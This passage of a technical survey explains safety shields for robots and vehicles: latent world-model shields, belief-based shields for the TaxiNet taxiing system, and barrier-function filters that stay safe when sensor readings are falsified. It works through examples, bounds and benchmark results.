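Their own shield instead uses the error it can observe. At each step it measures the distance between the latent state that the dynamics model predicted and the one the encoder computes from the new observation. It then draws a ball around the next prediction, with a radius based on the errors recorded so far, and takes the lowest V in the ball. Suppose the latent state were only the distance to the obstacle, and the model predicted 30 metres for the next step. With a radius of 1 metre, the worst case is 29 metres and the vehicle may carry on,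 but with a radius of 6 metres it is 24 metres and the shield brakes.

A method called adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. It uses the (1 − αₜ) quantile of past errors and updates αₜ after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

The term errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, the target α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05, so the shield starts from the 80th percentile of past errors. From there, an error above the radius raises the level to the 84th percentile, and an error within the radius lowers it to the 79th. The level settles where about one error in five exceeds the radius. A cap, calibrated on held-out runs, keeps the ball from growing until it contains physically meaningless states. The radius equals the cap at the start of a run, when there are few past errors.

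Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the error exceeds the radius, but it is loose. With the settings for their simulated arm and a run of 100 steps, the bound is 47% of the steps, with 95% probability. For very long runs it approaches 30%. The bound covers prediction errors, not accidents, and the errors could occur when they are most dangerous. It also assumes that the run resembles the calibration runs, which is doubtful in the conditions the shield is meant for.

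The practical results are more encouraging. In 480 runs, a real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed successful and failed throws under normal conditions, with a sudden forceful jerk, and with camera images that arrived ten steps late. Under normal conditions, all the shields rescued many failed throws. After the jerk, the new shield and the uncertainty-aware one still rescued many. With late images, the new shield rescued twice as many throws as the best of its three rivals. In a simulation, the arm had to move a globe without toppling a vase. When the researchers disturbed the model, the uncertainty-aware shield had the fewest failures but often left the arm stuck, while the new shield had the highest success rate.

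A shield of this kind can respond only after a prediction error has appeared. The slippery zone changed the car's speed as soon as the car entered it, which left time to steer away. On the wet road from the first section, however, a model trained on dry roads predicts the vehicle's position correctly while the vehicle cruises at a steady speed. The error appears only when the vehicle brakes, and if it first brakes at 25 metres, it is already 8 metres too late.

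Another weakness of the ball is that some of the latent states near a prediction don't correspond to anything that could happen. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, instead use a set of predictions that are close to the model's own by the measure used in its training, and exclude those that a detector flags as implausible. The shield learns V against an imagined adversary that picks the worst prediction in the set, as in a robust Markov decision process. In one example, a robot slides a fried egg onto a plate, and the same motion may land the egg or flip it, depending on how much oil is on the spatula. On a real arm, this approach reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

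### When a safe and an unsafe state look the same

All these shields can react only to information the encoder keeps. If the encoder maps a safe state and an unsafe one to the same latent state, the shield must treat any action the same way in both, so it can block an action in the unsafe state only by also blocking it in the safe one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how much conservatism an encoder causes in this way.

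They take recorded transitions, each consisting of a latent state, an action and a label for whether the outcome was safe, and sort them into cells of similar latent states and actions. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Suppose there are 100 safe transitions and 10 unsafe ones in four cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Unsafe transitions |
|---|---|---|
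| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 4 |
| D | 10 | 5 |

A shield that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe transition must refuse cells B, C and D. Those cells hold 60 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 60%. An encoder that put B's only unsafe transition in D instead would cut the overlap to 30%.

Mootz and colleagues used the measure to compare three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal past a block that is visible only to the camera. The first design trains a classifier on the latent states of an unchanged world model. The second also trains the world model on safety labels. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder for the shield on the safety labels. They calibrated all three shields to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

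| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted, if due to the block | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Labels added to world model | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The refusal rates are lower than the overlaps because the trained shields can make distinctions within a cell and may accept 2% of unsafe actions. The overlap also depends on how fine the cells are. With twice as many groups of latent states, it falls to 37% for the separate encoder. The overlap is therefore useful for ranking encoders at the same resolution, but it is a poor predictor of how many actions a finished shield will refuse.

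The most worrying results are in the column on the block. The world model's encoder received images of the block but did not keep it in the latent state. The test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, with an action that was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The shield on the unchanged world model made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. It still met its overall limit of about 2%, presumably because most of the unsafe actions in the data involved the walls. The shield with the separate encoder distinguished the scenes in 86% of the pairs. With this shield, the planner reached as many goals as it did without one, but the ball touched a wall in 6% of episodes, compared with 1% or fewer for the other two designs. All these results come from one maze and one world model.

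### Natural error and deliberate attack

None of these experiments included an attacker, and the adversary in Seo and Bajcsy's work exists only in the computation. The errors in the work by Seo and colleagues came from gaps in the training data, and the errors in the maze came from information the encoder had dropped. Cao and Bansal also deliberately caused errors with delayed images and sudden jerks, but they chose these disturbances in advance and did not adapt them to the shield.

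An attacker who can recreate the conditions in which natural error makes a shield fail can do at least as much harm as that error does. Good results under natural error don't show that a shield will withstand an attack, because an attacker looks for its weak spots, much as training leads a policy to them. The conformal thresholds, for example, are valid only if new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, and an attacker can choose runs from outside it.

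Without the cap, adaptive conformal inference guarantees its long-run miss rate for any sequence of errors, even one an adversary picks. But the shield computes each error from the camera image, so someone who can alter the image can also influence the error. In that case, a small error shows only that the images fit the model's predictions.

In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) consider a real attacker, one who knows the model's weights and can change every image slightly. They tested planners and evaluation systems, not shields, but one of their theorems applies to any system built on a latent state. If the encoder gives images of two different states the same latent state, and some action has different consequences in those two states, then no amount of training can make a dynamics model predict both correctly. As a defence, they propose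 training the encoder to give a slightly altered image the same latent state as the original, which made four families of world models significantly more robust. An encoder that separates two states on clean images may still give them the same latent state on altered ones, so the overlap measured on clean images is a lower bound on what a shield would face under attack.

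## An aircraft taxiing by camera: shields under misread positions

A learned world model supplies both the state and the predictions, so it is often hard to tell which caused a failure. The cause is easier to identify in taxiing by camera, because researchers treat the aircraft's movements as known. The only learned component the shield relies on is a neural network that estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and its estimates are often wrong.

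### One misread position

TaxiNet is an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. From each image, its network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line (the sideways error) and its angle to the line (the heading error). *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides the sideways error into five bands of 3.2 metres, from far left to far right, and the heading error into three bands of about 23 degrees. An aircraft more than 8 metres or 35 degrees off has failed. The model therefore has 15 working states and one failure state.

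*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on 11,108 images, the network chose the correct band for the sideways error in 62% of cases and for the heading error in 70%. It did worst near the left edge of the taxiway, where a mistake is most dangerous. Of 398 images taken from the far-left band, the network read 101 as far left, 145 as left and 152 (38%) as centre. A check that discarded 18% of all images as doubtful raised the share of correct far-left readings only from 25% to 30%.

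*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) models a taxiing aircraft that always rolls forward while a controller commands left, straight or right at each step. If the aircraft is in the centre and pointing straight ahead, a left turn takes it one band to the left, and it can still steer back. The same turn from the far-left band takes it off the taxiway. A correct shield therefore allows a left turn in the centre and blocks it at the far left, so misreading the aircraft's position can lead to the wrong decision.

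Suppose the aircraft is at the far left and the network reads "centre". The shield applies its rule for the centre and approves a left turn, which takes the aircraft off the taxiway even though the shield's rules and its model of the motion are correct. At the rates above, the shield would wrongly approve at least 38% of the left turns that a policy proposes from the far left.

### Keeping every state that is still possible

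The shield can use information from earlier steps as well as the latest image. An aircraft that was in the centre one step ago can't be at the far left now, because it moves at most one band per step. The standard model for using such information is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which extends the ordinary Markov decision process with a set of observations and the probability Z(o | s) of observing o in state s.

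From the past actions and observations, a shield can then compute a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states the system might be in. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) × Σ P(s, a, s′) b(s) / N

The sum runs over all previous states s, and N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the aircraft is equally likely to be in the centre or at the far left, and the network outputs "centre". The network labels 84% of images taken in the centre and 38% of those taken at the far left as "centre", so the probability of the far left falls from 50% to 0.38/(0.38 + 0.84), or 31%. If the aircraft stays in its band and the next output is also "centre", the probability falls to 17%.

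The second step is less secure than the first because the model assumes that each reading depends only on the current state. Successive camera images look much alike, so a network that misreads one will probably misread the next. If it does, the true probability that the aircraft is on the far left is higher than 17%.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that tracks only the belief support, the set of states with nonzero probability. A support is "winning" if some policy starting from it is certain to avoid the bad states and reaches the goal with probability 1. Whether such a policy exists depends only on which states are possible, because any chance of a violation rules a policy out. The shield allows an action only if every support that could follow it is also winning.

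Like other shields that permit no risk, this one needs no probabilities, so the sampling errors described in the second section can't affect it. It does need a list of the possible transitions and observations.

In tests on six grid tasks, an agent without a shield violated the rules in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and the shielded agent never did. Giving the agent the support (the set of possible states) as extra input, without the shield, did not make it safe. In one task, an agent has to reach an exit while evading a faster robot and can scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point the shield blocked two moves because the robot might have been nearby. The agent then scanned, which shrank the support.

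A taxiing aircraft has no such scan, and its network makes so many kinds of error that the support grows quickly. An aircraft at the far left and pointing left must turn right, while one at the far right and pointing right must turn left. Once both states are in the support, no command is safe for both, even if one of them has a probability of one in ten thousand. When researchers later computed this shield for TaxiNet, they found no winning support, so the guarantee never applied and the shield blocked nearly every run from the start.

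### A set of readings for each image

Scarbro and colleagues use the network's uncertainty to decide which states to consider. Their conformal shield applies conformal prediction, the statistical method from the previous section, to the network's output, which is a probability for each band. Labelled images held out of training determine a cut-off, and every band with a probability above it goes into a prediction set. For a new image from the same source, the set contains the true state with a probability the designers choose, such as 95%.

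The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. If the set contains the centre and the far left, the shield blocks a left turn. If it contains states that need opposite corrections, the shield blocks every action. The aircraft could then take another image, stop or alert a human operator. Stopping is usually acceptable on a taxiway, but many other systems have no safe fallback.

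Scarbro and colleagues trained, calibrated and tested the network on 5,500 images from a simulator, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. They evaluated the shield by putting the network's error rates into a mathematical model of the taxiing task, not by driving the robot with the shield switched on. A model checker, a program that analyzes such models, calculated how likely the aircraft was to fail, get stuck or complete its run. At 95% confidence, the aircraft was unlikely to get stuck and more likely to complete the run than with a shield that trusted the network's single best reading. At 99% and 99.5%, it was less likely to fail, but it got stuck so often that it was less likely to complete the run than with the simpler shield.

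The 95% is an average over the images used for calibration, so it depends on how often each state occurs among them. Suppose 4% of the calibration images come from the far left, about the share in the TaxiNet data. The prediction set contains the true state for 50% of those images and for 97% of the others, which gives an average of 95%. If a new policy spends 30% of its time at the far left, the average falls to 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 97%, or 83%, although the camera and the network have not changed.

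The condition that fails here is called exchangeability. It requires the new images to be as if drawn at random from the same pool as the calibration images. A change of policy can break it, and so can the shield, because blocking actions changes where the aircraft goes. The calibration data that Scarbro and colleagues describe come from an unshielded system that picks its commands at random. They suggest collecting new data with the shield switched on, recalibrating and repeating, but leave this to future work. They have therefore not yet proved even the single-step guarantee for the shield with a camera.

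### Bounding each misreading

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, by Scarbro and Mangal (2026), estimates each misreading probability separately instead of using the average. The share of far-left images that the network reads as "centre" does not depend on how often the aircraft is at the far left, so a new policy does not change it. This holds exactly only if the states are fine enough. The far-left band includes aircraft both 5 metres and 7.9 metres from the centre line, and the nearer one may look more central, so a policy that keeps to one edge of the band could still change the share.

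For each pair of true state and reading, the method computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, as the robust shield in the second section does for transitions. On its own, a count of 152 misreadings in 398 images gives a 95% interval from about 33% to 43%. The designers again divide the total allowance for error among all the intervals. Fog or a new camera could change the rates, and the guarantee then holds only if the new rates stay inside the intervals.

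Different rates within the intervals lead to different beliefs, so the shield has to track a set of beliefs, described by a lowest and a highest probability for each state. After each action and reading, it updates the set in three steps:

1. It moves every belief in the set forward according to the known dynamics.
2. It multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of getting this reading there, which may lie anywhere in its interval.
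3. It rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and records the new lowest and highest probability for each state.

Tracking the exact set is impractical because the number of its corners can grow at every step. Scarbro and Mangal enclose it in a larger set that linear programming, a standard optimization technique, can compute. The larger set contains every belief that could arise, but it may also contain some that could not, which makes the shield more conservative.

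The shield builds on an ordinary shield designed for a known state. For each belief in the set, it adds up the probabilities of the states in which the ordinary shield would allow the action. It allows the action if the lowest of these sums is at least a threshold β.

A two-state example from the paper shows the whole calculation. The state doesn't change, and the shield's current belief in state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A reading o then arrives. According to the data, its probability is between 0.65 and 0.95 in state 1, and the probability of the only other reading is between 0.10 and 0.30. The two must add up to 1, so the probability of o in state 1, written w₁, can only lie between 0.7 and 0.9. By the same reasoning, its probability in state 2, written w₂, lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The new belief in state 1 is

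b₁′ = b₁w₁ / (b₁w₁ + (1 − b₁)w₂).

This is lowest when state 1 starts out as unlikely as possible and the reading says as little as possible in its favour, with b₁ = 0.4, w₁ = 0.7 and w₂ = 0.4:

b₁′ = 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.24) = 7/13 ≈ 0.54.

At the other extreme, b₁′ is 27/31, or about 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, its score is the lower extreme, 7/13 (about 0.54), so the shield blocks it at a threshold of 0.6. A shield that used the middle of each range would compute 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15), or about 0.73, and allow the action. For the taxiing aircraft, state 1 could be the centre, state 2 the far left and the action a left turn.

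### What the bound is worth

Scarbro and Mangal prove that a system that starts in the safe set and obeys this shield stays there for H steps with a probability of at least

(βγ)^H.

Here β is the shield's threshold, H is the number of steps, and γ is the lowest probability that a system in the safe set stays there for one more step when it takes an action that the ordinary shield allows. The statement holds with the confidence that the designers chose for the intervals.

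In all the paper's experiments γ is 1, because the ordinary shields allow only actions that, according to the model, can't lead out of the safe set. With β = 0.95 and a run of 20 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At each step there is up to a 5% chance that the shield allows an action it would have blocked given the true state, and every such action counts as a failure in the proof. To guarantee 95% safety over 20 steps, β must be about 0.997. A later section covers how permitted risk adds up over a run.

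The bound is low, and it is also loose. In the TaxiNet simulations with β = 0.95, the aircraft avoided failure in 66% of runs with random perception errors and in 73% with adversarial ones. Runs in which the aircraft got stuck count as avoiding failure. Even these measured rates would be far too low for a passenger aircraft, so the results are useful mainly for comparing shields.

### Four benchmarks

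The comparison covers four simulated tasks. TaxiNet uses the real network's error rates. In Obstacle, an agent crosses a 7 × 7 grid with traps, with 50 states but only three observations. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, with 82 states and 82 observations. In Refuel, a rover must avoid obstacles without running out of fuel, with 344 states and 29 observations. The original Refuel was so easy that a trained agent needed almost no help, so Scarbro and Mangal removed the observations that showed whether the rover had crashed or had any fuel left.

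A trained policy proposes each action, and if the shield blocks it, the system takes a random allowed action instead. A run ends in failure, gets stuck if the shield blocks every action, or counts as safe if it lasts the full 15 to 30 steps. The comparison includes the interval shield, the support-based shield of Carr and colleagues, and three others. The "latest reading" shield uses only the most recent reading. The "single belief" shield tracks one belief computed from point estimates. The "sampled beliefs" shield tracks up to 500 beliefs drawn from the possible ones, which takes less computation than the interval shield but may miss the worst belief.

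The table gives the percentage of runs that failed, got stuck or ended safely, with 200 runs per entry. Each shield uses the threshold at which it failed least often.

| Task | Shield | Random errors: fail / stuck / safe | Adversarial errors: fail / stuck / safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Interval | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 27 / 34.5 / 38.5 |
| TaxiNet | Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 34.5 / 22 / 43.5 |
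| TaxiNet | Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 37.5 / 14 / 48.5 |
| TaxiNet | Latest reading | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 |
| TaxiNet | Support-based | 9 / 91 / 0 | 3.5 / 96.5 / 0 |
| Obstacle | Interval | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | 7.5 / 78.5 / 14 |
| Obstacle | Sampled beliefs | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 8.5 / 79 / 12.5 |
| Obstacle | Single belief | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 12 / 56.5 / 31.5 |
| Obstacle | Latest reading | 1 / 99 / 0 | 2 / 98 / 0 |
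| Obstacle | Support-based | 1 / 99 / 0 | 2 / 98 / 0 |
| CartPole | Sampled beliefs | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 |
| CartPole | Single belief | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 3 / 0 / 97 |
| CartPole | Latest reading | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 |
| CartPole | Support-based | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 |
| Refuel | Sampled beliefs | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 89 / 11 |
| Refuel | Single belief | 0 / 84 / 16 | 0 / 58.5 / 41.5 |
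| Refuel | Latest reading | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 | 0.5 / 94.5 / 5 |

On TaxiNet, the interval shield failed in 25.5% of runs and the single belief in 35.5%, but I would not put much weight on the gap. The 25.5% comes from a threshold of 0.90, and at the stricter 0.95 the interval shield failed in 34% of runs. Picking the best of nine thresholds, each tested on 200 runs, favours lucky results, as with the 100 bridges. In a further test with adversarial errors, which also varied the width of the intervals, the lowest failure rates were 27% for the interval shield and 29.5% for the single belief, but the single belief completed 70% of its runs safely, compared with 53.5% for the interval shield.

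The gap in failure rates is larger on Obstacle, but the interval shield got stuck in four runs out of five, and a stuck run can't fail later. Among the runs that did not get stuck, the interval shield failed in 11 of 39 (28%) and the single-belief shield in 32 of 95 (34%). Most of the interval shield's lower failure rate therefore comes from ending runs early.

CartPole hardly needs any of this, because a single observation almost identifies the state. On Refuel, the strict thresholds mostly left the rover stuck. With a threshold of 0.5, the "latest reading" shield, the simplest one, completed 97% of runs safely and failed in the other 3%, so it would be the better choice on this task for a designer who can accept a few failures.

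Scarbro and Mangal also compared their interval shield with the conformal one in simulation, using the network's errors on the images from the earlier study. At its safest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs with random errors and got stuck in 85.5%. The interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. With its confidence lowered to 95%, the conformal shield never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs. The comparison assumes the calibration data still match the shielded runs, so it doesn't measure the damage from a change of policy.

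No shield can make up for information the camera doesn't provide. Scarbro and Mangal suspect that this missing information explains most of the remaining failures on TaxiNet, where several positions stay plausible after each reading.

### Cost and the adversary

The table omits the interval shield for CartPole and Refuel because its updates took too much computation. It omits the support-based shield for Refuel because the rover could reach too many supports. On TaxiNet, one decision took 83 milliseconds with the interval shield, 21 with the sampled beliefs and about 0.01 with the single belief. The interval shield would just be fast enough for the example vehicle, whose shield checks every 100 milliseconds, but the TaxiNet model has only 16 states.

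The adversary in these experiments has limited power. It controls only the misreading rates, which must stay inside the learned intervals, and it fixes one pattern of rates for the whole run, so it can't react to what the aircraft does. An optimizer searched in advance for a pattern that would harm the interval shield, wherever that shield was feasible, and the other shields then faced the same pattern. A pattern aimed at the single-belief shield might have harmed it more. On Obstacle, that shield failed less often with adversarial errors than with random ones, which suggests that the pattern was far from its worst case.

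The interval shield's proof covers a stronger adversary, who may choose new error rates within the intervals at every step. Scarbro and Mangal did not test this adversary because it matches the assumption behind their own shields and would have favored those shields. Neither the tests nor the proof covers an attacker who falsifies the sensor readings, because that attacker has no reason to keep the error rates within limits learned from ordinary images.

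## Falsified sensors and barrier-function filters

Much of the research on attackers who falsify sensor readings uses barrier-function filters, a type of shield for continuous motion such as driving or flying. These filters calculate how fast the system is approaching the edge of the safe set and change the proposed action only as much as necessary. They do not need a list of states and allowed actions.

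### The barrier function and its filter

A barrier function h is non-negative exactly on the safe set. For the example vehicle, at distance d from the obstacle and speed v, a natural choice is

h = d − v² / (2 × 8),

which is the number of metres that would be left over after an emergency stop. At 20 m/s, h is 10 at a distance of 35 metres, 0 at 25 metres and negative any closer.

The filter allows an action u in state x only if

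ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x).

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the action, and α is a positive constant that the designers choose. The safety margin h can shrink no faster than α times its current size. This limit falls to zero as the margin does, so h never becomes negative.

For the vehicle, u is the braking rate. Each second, the distance shrinks by v metres and the stopping distance by vu/8 metres, so ḣ = −v + vu/8. With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the inequality requires no braking at 45 metres, at least 4 m/s² at 35 metres and the full 8 m/s² at 25 metres. A larger α delays the intervention. With α = 10 per second, the filter does nothing until the distance falls to 27 metres, much like the shield in the earlier sections.

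Usually many actions satisfy the inequality, and the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal:

minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² over all u with ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x).

At 35 metres, if the policy proposes braking at 1 m/s², the filter raises this to 4 m/s², but it leaves a proposal of 6 m/s² unchanged.

### A false distance

The proof that h stays non-negative assumes that the filter receives the true state x. It receives only an estimate x̂, which an attacker may be able to falsify. In the first section, a distance sensor that read 5 metres too long made the vehicle hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s, and a barrier-function filter fails in the same way. When the sensor reads 25 metres, the filter calculates a margin of zero and commands full braking, but the true margin is −5 metres. Full braking only keeps the margin constant, so the vehicle crashes even though the estimated state satisfied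 the inequality throughout.

Arnström and Teixeira (2024) have shown that false readings which a standard alarm misses can defeat filters of this kind.

### Margins for errors in the state

If designers know how large the error can be, they can tighten the inequality to allow for it. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, use the condition

ḣ(x̂, u) − ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖) ≥ −α h(x̂),

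where ε is the largest possible distance between the estimate and the true state. L₁ and L₂ limit how much the terms of the original inequality can change per unit of error. L₂ covers the effect of the action, which often depends on the state, so an error in the state makes the result of a strong action harder to predict.

If the example vehicle's distance error is at most 5 metres, its speed reading is correct and α = 1, then L₁ is 1 and L₂ is 0. The filter therefore subtracts 5 from the left side and requires full braking at a reading of 30 metres. If that reading is correct, the vehicle brakes 5 metres earlier than necessary. An error in the speed would make L₂ positive, because braking at a given rate shortens the stopping distance faster at high speed.

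The true state is guaranteed to stay in the safe set as long as the error never exceeds ε and some action always satisfies the tightened condition. The second requirement is hard to meet on a Segway, a two-wheeled self-balancing vehicle, because it has to drive its wheels forward and lean back before it can slow down. Cosner and colleagues therefore gave the filter a backup controller that returns the Segway to upright balance. The filter simulates this manoeuvre one second ahead and keeps the Segway in states from which the manoeuvre would succeed.

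The Segway had to stay behind a line 2 metres from its starting position while its controller drove it forward at 1 m/s. In simulation, with a position estimate 0.4 metres too short, the ordinary filter let the Segway cross the line and the robust filter did not. On the real machine, a camera supplied the position. The researchers had chosen an error bound of 0.4 metres after comparing position estimates with motion-capture measurements. With the ordinary filter, the Segway crossed the line after 6.7 seconds, although its estimated position stayed behind it. With the robust filter, the Segway stayed behind the line.

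This demonstration covers one manoeuvre with natural camera errors. An attacker would not have to keep the errors within a bound that engineers measured under normal conditions.

*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) develops the combination further for systems with limited actuators. Its filter subtracts an error allowance at every point of the predicted backup path, and the paper proves that the true system stays safe even though the filter uses only the state estimate. Near the edge of the safe set, corrections to the estimate could make the filter switch rapidly between actions. Treating these corrections as unknown and allowing for the worst one reduced the switching.

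### A filter that needs no error bound

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, add a margin that doesn't depend on the size of the error. One version of their condition is

ḣ(x̂, u) + α h(x̂) ≥ γ₁s + γ₂s².

Here s measures how strongly the action affects h in the current state, and the designers choose the positive constants γ₁ and γ₂. A wrong estimate does harm by leading to a wrong action. If that action differs from the right one by D, ḣ changes by at most s × D, so the margin has to be large where s is large.

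If D is at most γ₁, the term γ₁s offsets the whole effect, and the system stays in the original safe set. If D is larger, the quadratic term limits the shortfall to at most (D − γ₁)² / (4γ₂). The value of h then cannot fall below −(D − γ₁)² / (4αγ₂), so the filter keeps the system in an enlarged version of the safe set.

For example, a robot approaches a line it must not cross. It can set its speed directly, and h is its distance to the line. With α, γ₁ and γ₂ all equal to 1, the filter limits the robot's speed in metres per second to the measured distance in metres minus 2. The robot stops 2 metres before the line if the sensor is correct, 1 metre before it if the sensor reads 1 metre too long, and 1 metre past it if the sensor reads 3 metres too long.

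Designers can therefore build this filter without knowing the error, but they still need an error bound to know which guarantee applies. It is also easier to prove that this filter exists than that the measurement-robust version does, because any ordinary barrier function works if the actions have no limits. Braking is limited, however. At the edge of the example vehicle's safe set, stopping in time already takes the full 8 m/s², which leaves no braking for the extra margin, so its designers would need a smaller safe set.

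Nanayakkara and colleagues tested the filter only in simulation, with estimates that always made the system look safer than it was. A robot had to stay in a corridor while following a path that led outside it. With the ordinary filter, the robot left the corridor at errors as small as 0.1. The robust filter kept it inside for errors up to a limit that depended on γ₁ and γ₂. Large values made the filter very conservative. With both set to 2 and an error of 0.1, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor instead of following the path. Very large values can even reduce robustness, because the filter then reacts sharply to small changes in the estimate.

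They also compared the two methods on a simple system that started slightly outside its safe set. When the error exceeded a certain level, the system drifted away without limit under the measurement-robust filter but stayed within bounds under the new one. This is an advantage of the new method, but it does not contradict the measurement-robust guarantee, which did not cover that starting point.

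### Limiting the error with an alarm

One way to limit an attacker is with an alarm, which in its standard form goes off when the difference between a sensor reading and the model's prediction exceeds a threshold. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, consider an attacker who controls all the sensors but wants to avoid setting off the alarm. They call a system attack-robust if the estimation error under such an attack can't exceed the largest error in normal operation. A robust filter designed for normal errors then also handles the errors caused by such an attack.

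They derive a sufficient condition for this that depends on the system, the estimator and the threshold but not on the attacker's strategy, so engineers can check it in advance. The condition is hard to satisfy. If designers set the threshold high enough to rule out false alarms, the calculated error bound under attack is at least as large as the normal one, and the two are rarely equal in practice. Designers who want robustness to attacks will probably have to accept some false alarms.

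The method also works only for systems in which an error in the estimate dies out by itself. This happens with the temperature of a cooling tank, which ends up at the temperature of its surroundings whatever the initial estimate was, but not with a vehicle's position, where an estimate that is 5 metres off stays 5 metres off until a true reading corrects it. Stafström and colleagues suggest adding a local controller to stabilise an unstable system, but their example uses the true state, so the controller would still need a trustworthy measurement.

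Designers can also make the estimator rely less on its sensors. Ignoring the sensors entirely would remove the attacker's influence but also discard all useful information. Stafström and colleagues propose an optimization that balances error in normal operation against error under attack, using a weight that the designers set.

### Recovering the state when some sensors are false

The other approach limits how many sensors the attacker controls but lets the false readings take any value. In *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who knows the system, its state and the defence, and who controls a fixed set of at most s of the p sensors. The system is linear, meaning the next state and the true readings are weighted sums of the current state and action.

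Whether the filter can recover the true state depends on how redundant the sensors are. A system is observable if its readings over several steps, together with the known actions, determine its state. It is r-sparse observable if it remains observable after any r sensors are removed. Tan and colleagues build on an earlier result that the true state can always be recovered when up to s sensors are falsified exactly when the system is 2s-sparse observable.

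The factor of two arises because the filter looks for p − s sensors whose readings fit a single state. Up to s of these may be false, so at least p − 2s are correct. If those are enough to determine the state, the whole group can fit only the true state. For example, if one of three distance sensors is false, any two that agree include a correct one, so their shared reading is right. If there are only two sensors and they disagree, the filter cannot tell which is false.

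When the system is only s-sparse observable, several states may fit the readings. Tan and colleagues prove that their number is finite, and compute all of them as follows:

1. Take every possible group of p − s sensors in turn and suppose that all its members are honest.
2. Look for a state a few steps ago that explains all the group's readings since then. If there is none, discard the group.
3. Use the model and the known actions to calculate the present state from that past state.
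4. Collect the results from all the groups.

At least one group contains no falsified sensors, so the true state is always among the candidates. The drawback is the number of groups, which rises from 56 when 3 of 8 sensors may be falsified to 38,760 when 6 of 20 may be.

### An action that is safe for every candidate

The secure safety filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the barrier inequality for every candidate state. The simulations use a discrete-time version, in which the margin h after each step must be at least (1 − γ) times its value before the step, for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.05, h may shrink by at most 5% per step in each candidate state.

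Suppose the example vehicle has two distance sensors and two speed sensors, and at most one gives false readings. The distance sensors read 40 and 24 metres, and both speed sensors read 16 m/s. The filter checks each of the four possible groups of three sensors. It discards the two groups that contain both distance sensors, because those sensors contradict each other. The other two groups give two candidate states, one at 40 metres and one at 24 metres, both with a speed of 16 m/s.

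At this speed the vehicle needs 16 metres to stop. With α = 1, the inequality gives:

| Distance | Safety margin h | Braking required |
|---|---|---|
| 24 m (candidate) | 8 m | at least 4 m/s² |
| 40 m (candidate) | 24 m | none |
| 32 m (average of the two) | 16 m | none |

If the policy proposes no braking, the filter brakes at 4 m/s², which is safe for both candidates. A filter that used the average would not brake, although the obstacle may be only 24 metres away.

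Further readings may show which distance is false. If one sensor stayed at 40 metres while the vehicle moved forward, its readings would no longer fit the speed, and the filter would discard the groups that contain it. But if both distances keep shrinking at the right rate, the filter cannot rule out either. It must then keep braking as if the shorter distance were correct, even if that is the one the attacker falsified. This protects passengers from a collision, but an attacker who controls a single sensor could still strand them by making the vehicle stop on an empty road.

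### Simulations and flights

Tan and colleagues simulated a vehicle moving in a plane, with two sensors for each position coordinate and two for each velocity component. Their theory shows that one false sensor can make the vehicle's position uncertain, but not its velocity, because velocity can also be calculated from the change in position. Designers can therefore guarantee in advance that a speed limit will hold whichever sensor is false, but they can't guarantee the same for a limit on position.

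In the simulated attack, three of the vehicle's eight sensors gave false readings, and the vehicle had to keep its positions and velocities between −4 and 4. The filter found four candidate states but could not identify the true one. It still kept the vehicle within these limits throughout and changed the proposed actions only when necessary. The sensors had only slight noise, and the researchers note that the method may be too slow for large systems.

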